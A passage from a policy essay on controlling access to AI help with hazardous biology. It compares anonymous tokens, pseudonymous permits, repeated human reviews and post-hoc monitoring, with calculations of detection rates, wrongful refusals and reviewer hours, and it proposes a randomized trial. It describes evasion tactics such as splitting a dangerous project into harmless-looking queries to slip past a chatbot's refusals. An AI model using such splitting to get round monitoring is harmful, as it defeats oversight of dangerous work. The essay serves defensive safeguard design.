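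*The Privacy Pass Architecture* (Davidson, Iyengar and Wood, 2024) divides this work on the internet among three roles. An attester checks the user, an issuer signs the tokens, and the website or service accepts each token once. For the virologist, her institution could be the attester and the AI company the service. *STAR* (2026) adds a limit on how many tokens each user can redeem in each time window. Refunds are also possible, but the user has to get a new token back. The IETF's *Privacy Pass Reverse Flow* (2026) explains that presenting the same token twice would let the service link the two requests.

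Some schemes reveal a user who cheats. In Crapis and Buterin's design, each ticket corresponds to a straight line, *y* = *k* + *ax*, where *k* is the user's secret key and *a* is a slope specific to that ticket. Each request reveals one point on the line, with *x* derived from the request's text. Infinitely many lines pass through one point, so a single request doesn't reveal *k*. If the user spends the ticket on two different requests, the service can solve for *k* from the two points. For example, the points (2, 13) and (5, 22) give a slope of 3 and a key of 7.

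This identifies only people who spend a ticket twice. A thief or dishonest insider who stays within the 200 requests can ask dangerous questions without revealing his identity. Rescorla and Barnes (2026) acknowledge this trade-off in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, their proposal for automated visitors to websites. Under that proposal, a site can still limit each visitor's rate, but it can't keep a list of banned visitors or audit what any one visitor does over time.

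There are partial remedies. Schlesinger and Meunier point out that a service can end an anonymous session by refusing to return the remaining balance, although the person may come back with a new credential. Crapis and Buterin would require a second deposit. If a request breaks the service's rules, the service can destroy this deposit but not keep it. That might deter someone who wants to save money, but hardly someone who has spent months planning an attack and regards the deposit as an expense.

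The virologist may also be less anonymous than the mathematics implies. In the discussion of Crapis and Buterin's proposal, a former Hugging Face engineer argued that a service could use the length and timing of requests to link them again. Another participant thought that a long-term user's prompts would identify her anyway. Identification is especially likely in a field where only a handful of laboratories study the same strains.

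The technology isn't settled either. *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Hernandez, Yun and Wood, 2026) specifies a credential that a user can present a fixed number of times. In July 2026 their working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, stopped work on it. The group had not found an attractive version whose anonymity would survive quantum computers. Without that protection, a company that stored requests today might be able to link them years from now.

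For hazardous biology, a pseudonym would be a better compromise than full anonymity, which gives up too much oversight. The AI company would see the permit number and every request made under it, while only the biosafety officer's institution would know whose permit it was. If the requests looked dangerous, the company could suspend the permit at once and ask the institution for the name. This would hide her identity from the company's ordinary staff while still letting a reviewer read all her requests together.

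### What repeated reviews catch

Suppose that each review catches a misuser with probability *q* and that the reviews are independent. The chance of passing *n* of them is (1 − *q*)^*n*. If each review also wrongly refuses an honest laboratory with probability *f*, the chance of at least one wrongful refusal is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. With *q* = 0.10 and *f* = 0.02, the results are:

| Reviews | Misuser passes all of them | Honest laboratory gets at least one refusal |
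|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 2% |
| 5 | 59% | 10% |
| 20 | 12% | 33% |
| 40 | 1.5% | 55% |

Twenty reviews stop most misusers, but a third of honest laboratories would get at least one refusal. The virologist has forty tasks, so she would more likely than not get one.

Misusers are also very rare, so a refusal is weak evidence of guilt. If a company reviews 5,000 permit applications a month and one is from a misuser, it refuses about 100 honest applications a month. It refuses the misuser's application only once in ten months on average, so there are about 1,000 wrongful refusals for each correct one. A refusal should therefore lead to a question or a second reading, never to an automatic ban.

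### Why twenty reviews may not give twenty chances

The 12% figure depends on the reviewers deciding independently, which is the weakest assumption in the calculation, especially if each reviewer can see that earlier ones approved the same story.

The result changes a lot if half of all misusers have a cover story that no reviewer doubts, and each review has a 20% chance of catching each of the others. The first review still catches 10% of misusers on average. But after twenty reviews, all of the first half and about 1% of the second half have got through, so 51% of misusers succeed instead of 12%. More reviews would hardly lower that figure, so the company would need a different kind of check, such as a call to the head of the laboratory.

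Wrongful refusals cluster too. If a quarter of honest laboratories look unusual and face an 8% refusal rate, while the rest face none, the average is still 2%. Over twenty reviews, 20% of laboratories get at least one refusal, compared with 33% if all faced the same 2% rate, but the unusual ones average 1.6 refusals. The unusual ones would tend to be new organizations and laboratories in countries the reviewers don't know well.

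A misuser can also divide a project into parts that each look harmless, so that a reviewer who sees one part at a time has almost nothing to detect. Wybitul describes this problem for chatbots, which may refuse a plainly harmful question and then answer a series of ordinary ones that add up to it. Baum and colleagues expect a similar problem in DNA screening, because software that predicts what a design does needs the whole design.

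If a misuser splits a project into twenty queries and each has a 0.5% chance of raising suspicion, all twenty pass review about 90% of the time (0.995^20). A single reviewer who sees the whole project and catches misuse 30% of the time lets only 70% through. A per-query permit would thus require twenty times as many decisions and stop fewer misusers.

This is another reason to make the project the unit of review. It also means the reviewer of the twentieth permit has to read the previous nineteen, including those from the laboratory's other members. Once or twice a year, a company could have a new reviewer who hasn't seen the earlier decisions read each laboratory's complete file. None of this works if anonymous tokens prevent the company from linking requests.

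### The hours that reviews take

Reviewing a million restricted requests a month at five minutes each would take about 83,000 hours, which is more than 550 reviewers working 150 hours a month. If the same requests came under 5,000 project permits that each took 30 minutes to review, the work would take 2,500 hours, or about 17 reviewers. The company would need somewhat more than 17, because applications don't arrive evenly and urgent cases need someone on call.

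Each permit covers 200 requests, so the reviewer spends an average of nine seconds per request. This is practical only because the reviewer judges the project and software compares each request with the project's purpose. If the company cut permits to 10 requests each, it would have to review 100,000 permits a month, which would take 50,000 hours. Smaller permits limit the damage from a stolen account, but review time rises in proportion to the number of permits.

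For the virologist herself, the main burden is delay. She spends ten hours a year filling out forty 15-minute forms. If each approval takes two working days, she also spends 80 working days a year with an application pending. She can do other work on most of those days, but she has to wait when the next step of an experiment depends on the answer. Cutting the approval time from two days to two hours would probably help her more than shortening the form.

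### Permits against standing access with monitoring

A fairer comparison for per-use permits than standing access with no checks between renewals is standing access with good monitoring, where software and analysts examine each task soon after the model has helped with it. Like permits, this monitoring gives the company repeated chances to catch a misuser, but honest users never have to wait.

Reviewing each task in advance prevents only slightly more misuse than reviewing it immediately afterwards, if both reviews are equally likely to detect the misuser. Suppose he needs 20 tasks, each review has a 10% chance of catching him, and the company ends his access as soon as it does. He completes 7.9 tasks on average if the review comes before each task and 8.8 if it comes immediately afterwards, a difference of less than one task. If analysts take so long to act that he can finish up to three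 more tasks in the meantime, the gap grows to about 3.4 tasks.

The detection rates may differ, however, and it isn't obvious which would be higher. An advance reviewer sees what the applicant chooses to write, which a misuser will make as reassuring as he can, while an analyst sees what the user asked and what the model answered. A stated purpose helps the analyst too, even if nobody reviews it in advance.

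Monitoring also costs less. Wybitul puts the one-time price of an identity check at under $2 per user. If reviewers cost $60 an hour, forty half-hour reviews for the virologist would cost $1,200 a year. Wybitul adds that a company can require verification only for answers it would otherwise refuse, which leaves honest users no worse off. The same is true of a permit for a newly released capability, but not of one that replaces access users already have.

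Permits work best where a single use can do most of the harm. If the model outputs one finished dangerous design, an alert an hour later comes too late. Such uses are also rare enough for a person to review each one, and a researcher who has worked on a design for a month can usually wait a day for the review. The reviewer can also check facts that don't appear in any log, such as whether the institution has approved the work.

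Help with a failing cell culture, by contrast, involves many small questions, most of which do little harm on their own, and a delay can ruin the experiment. Standing access with monitoring suits it better, provided that analysts read the alerts and can cut off an account within hours.

For the poultry vaccine, this means a lighter scheme than forty full reviews. The virologist could have standing access to troubleshooting, a project permit for the work on antibody escape, and an individual check for each of the ten designs. A thief with her password but not her security key would not get access through any of these.

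### A trial to separate hassle from detection

These calculations can't establish what *q* is, or whether permits would reduce hazardous requests mainly because applying is a nuisance, as the database check in Kentucky seems to have done. A company could find out with a randomized trial. It would assign whole laboratories instead of individuals, because colleagues share accounts and advice, and it would use only its less hazardous restricted capabilities. All four groups would keep the usual monitoring:

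| Group | Application form | Advance review by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Standing access | No | No |
| Form only | Yes | No, software approves every application |
| Review only | No | Yes, using existing documents and logs |
| Full permit | Yes | Yes |

The laboratories would know that software approves some applications, but not which ones. In the review-only group, a reviewer would examine each new project before the model helped with it, and the laboratory would hear about the review only if the reviewer objected.

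The difference in requests between the form-only and standing-access groups would measure the effect of the form. That effect would include any unease about being watched, which the Kentucky study could not separate from hassle. Adding a fifth group that fills out the same form but is told nobody reads it could separate the two.

Detection has to be measured separately, because a trial might run for years without a real misuser. The company could hire biologists to submit planted projects, with a harmless stand-in for the dangerous goal, without telling reviewers which ones they are. Some of these projects should be submitted in parts, since reviews are likely to be weakest there. If reviewers caught 30% of the planted projects and ordinary monitoring caught 10%, about 62 planted projects in each of the two groups would give an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference.

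Measuring the effect on honest users would take more laboratories. If laboratories average 40 restricted tasks a year with a standard deviation of 20, the trial would need nearly 800 of them for the same chance of detecting a 10% fall in tasks caused by the form. Using each laboratory's previous year as a baseline would reduce that number, perhaps by more than half. The company should also record how long projects were delayed, whether applicants asked for larger permits than they used, and how many moved work to another model.

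A fall in requests wouldn't count as a success on its own, since nearly all of the lost requests would come from honest researchers. The company should drop the full permit if it caught no more planted projects than standing access did. The form would be worth keeping only if reviewers caught clearly more planted projects with it than through silent review. Otherwise, the company could keep the reviewers and abolish the form.
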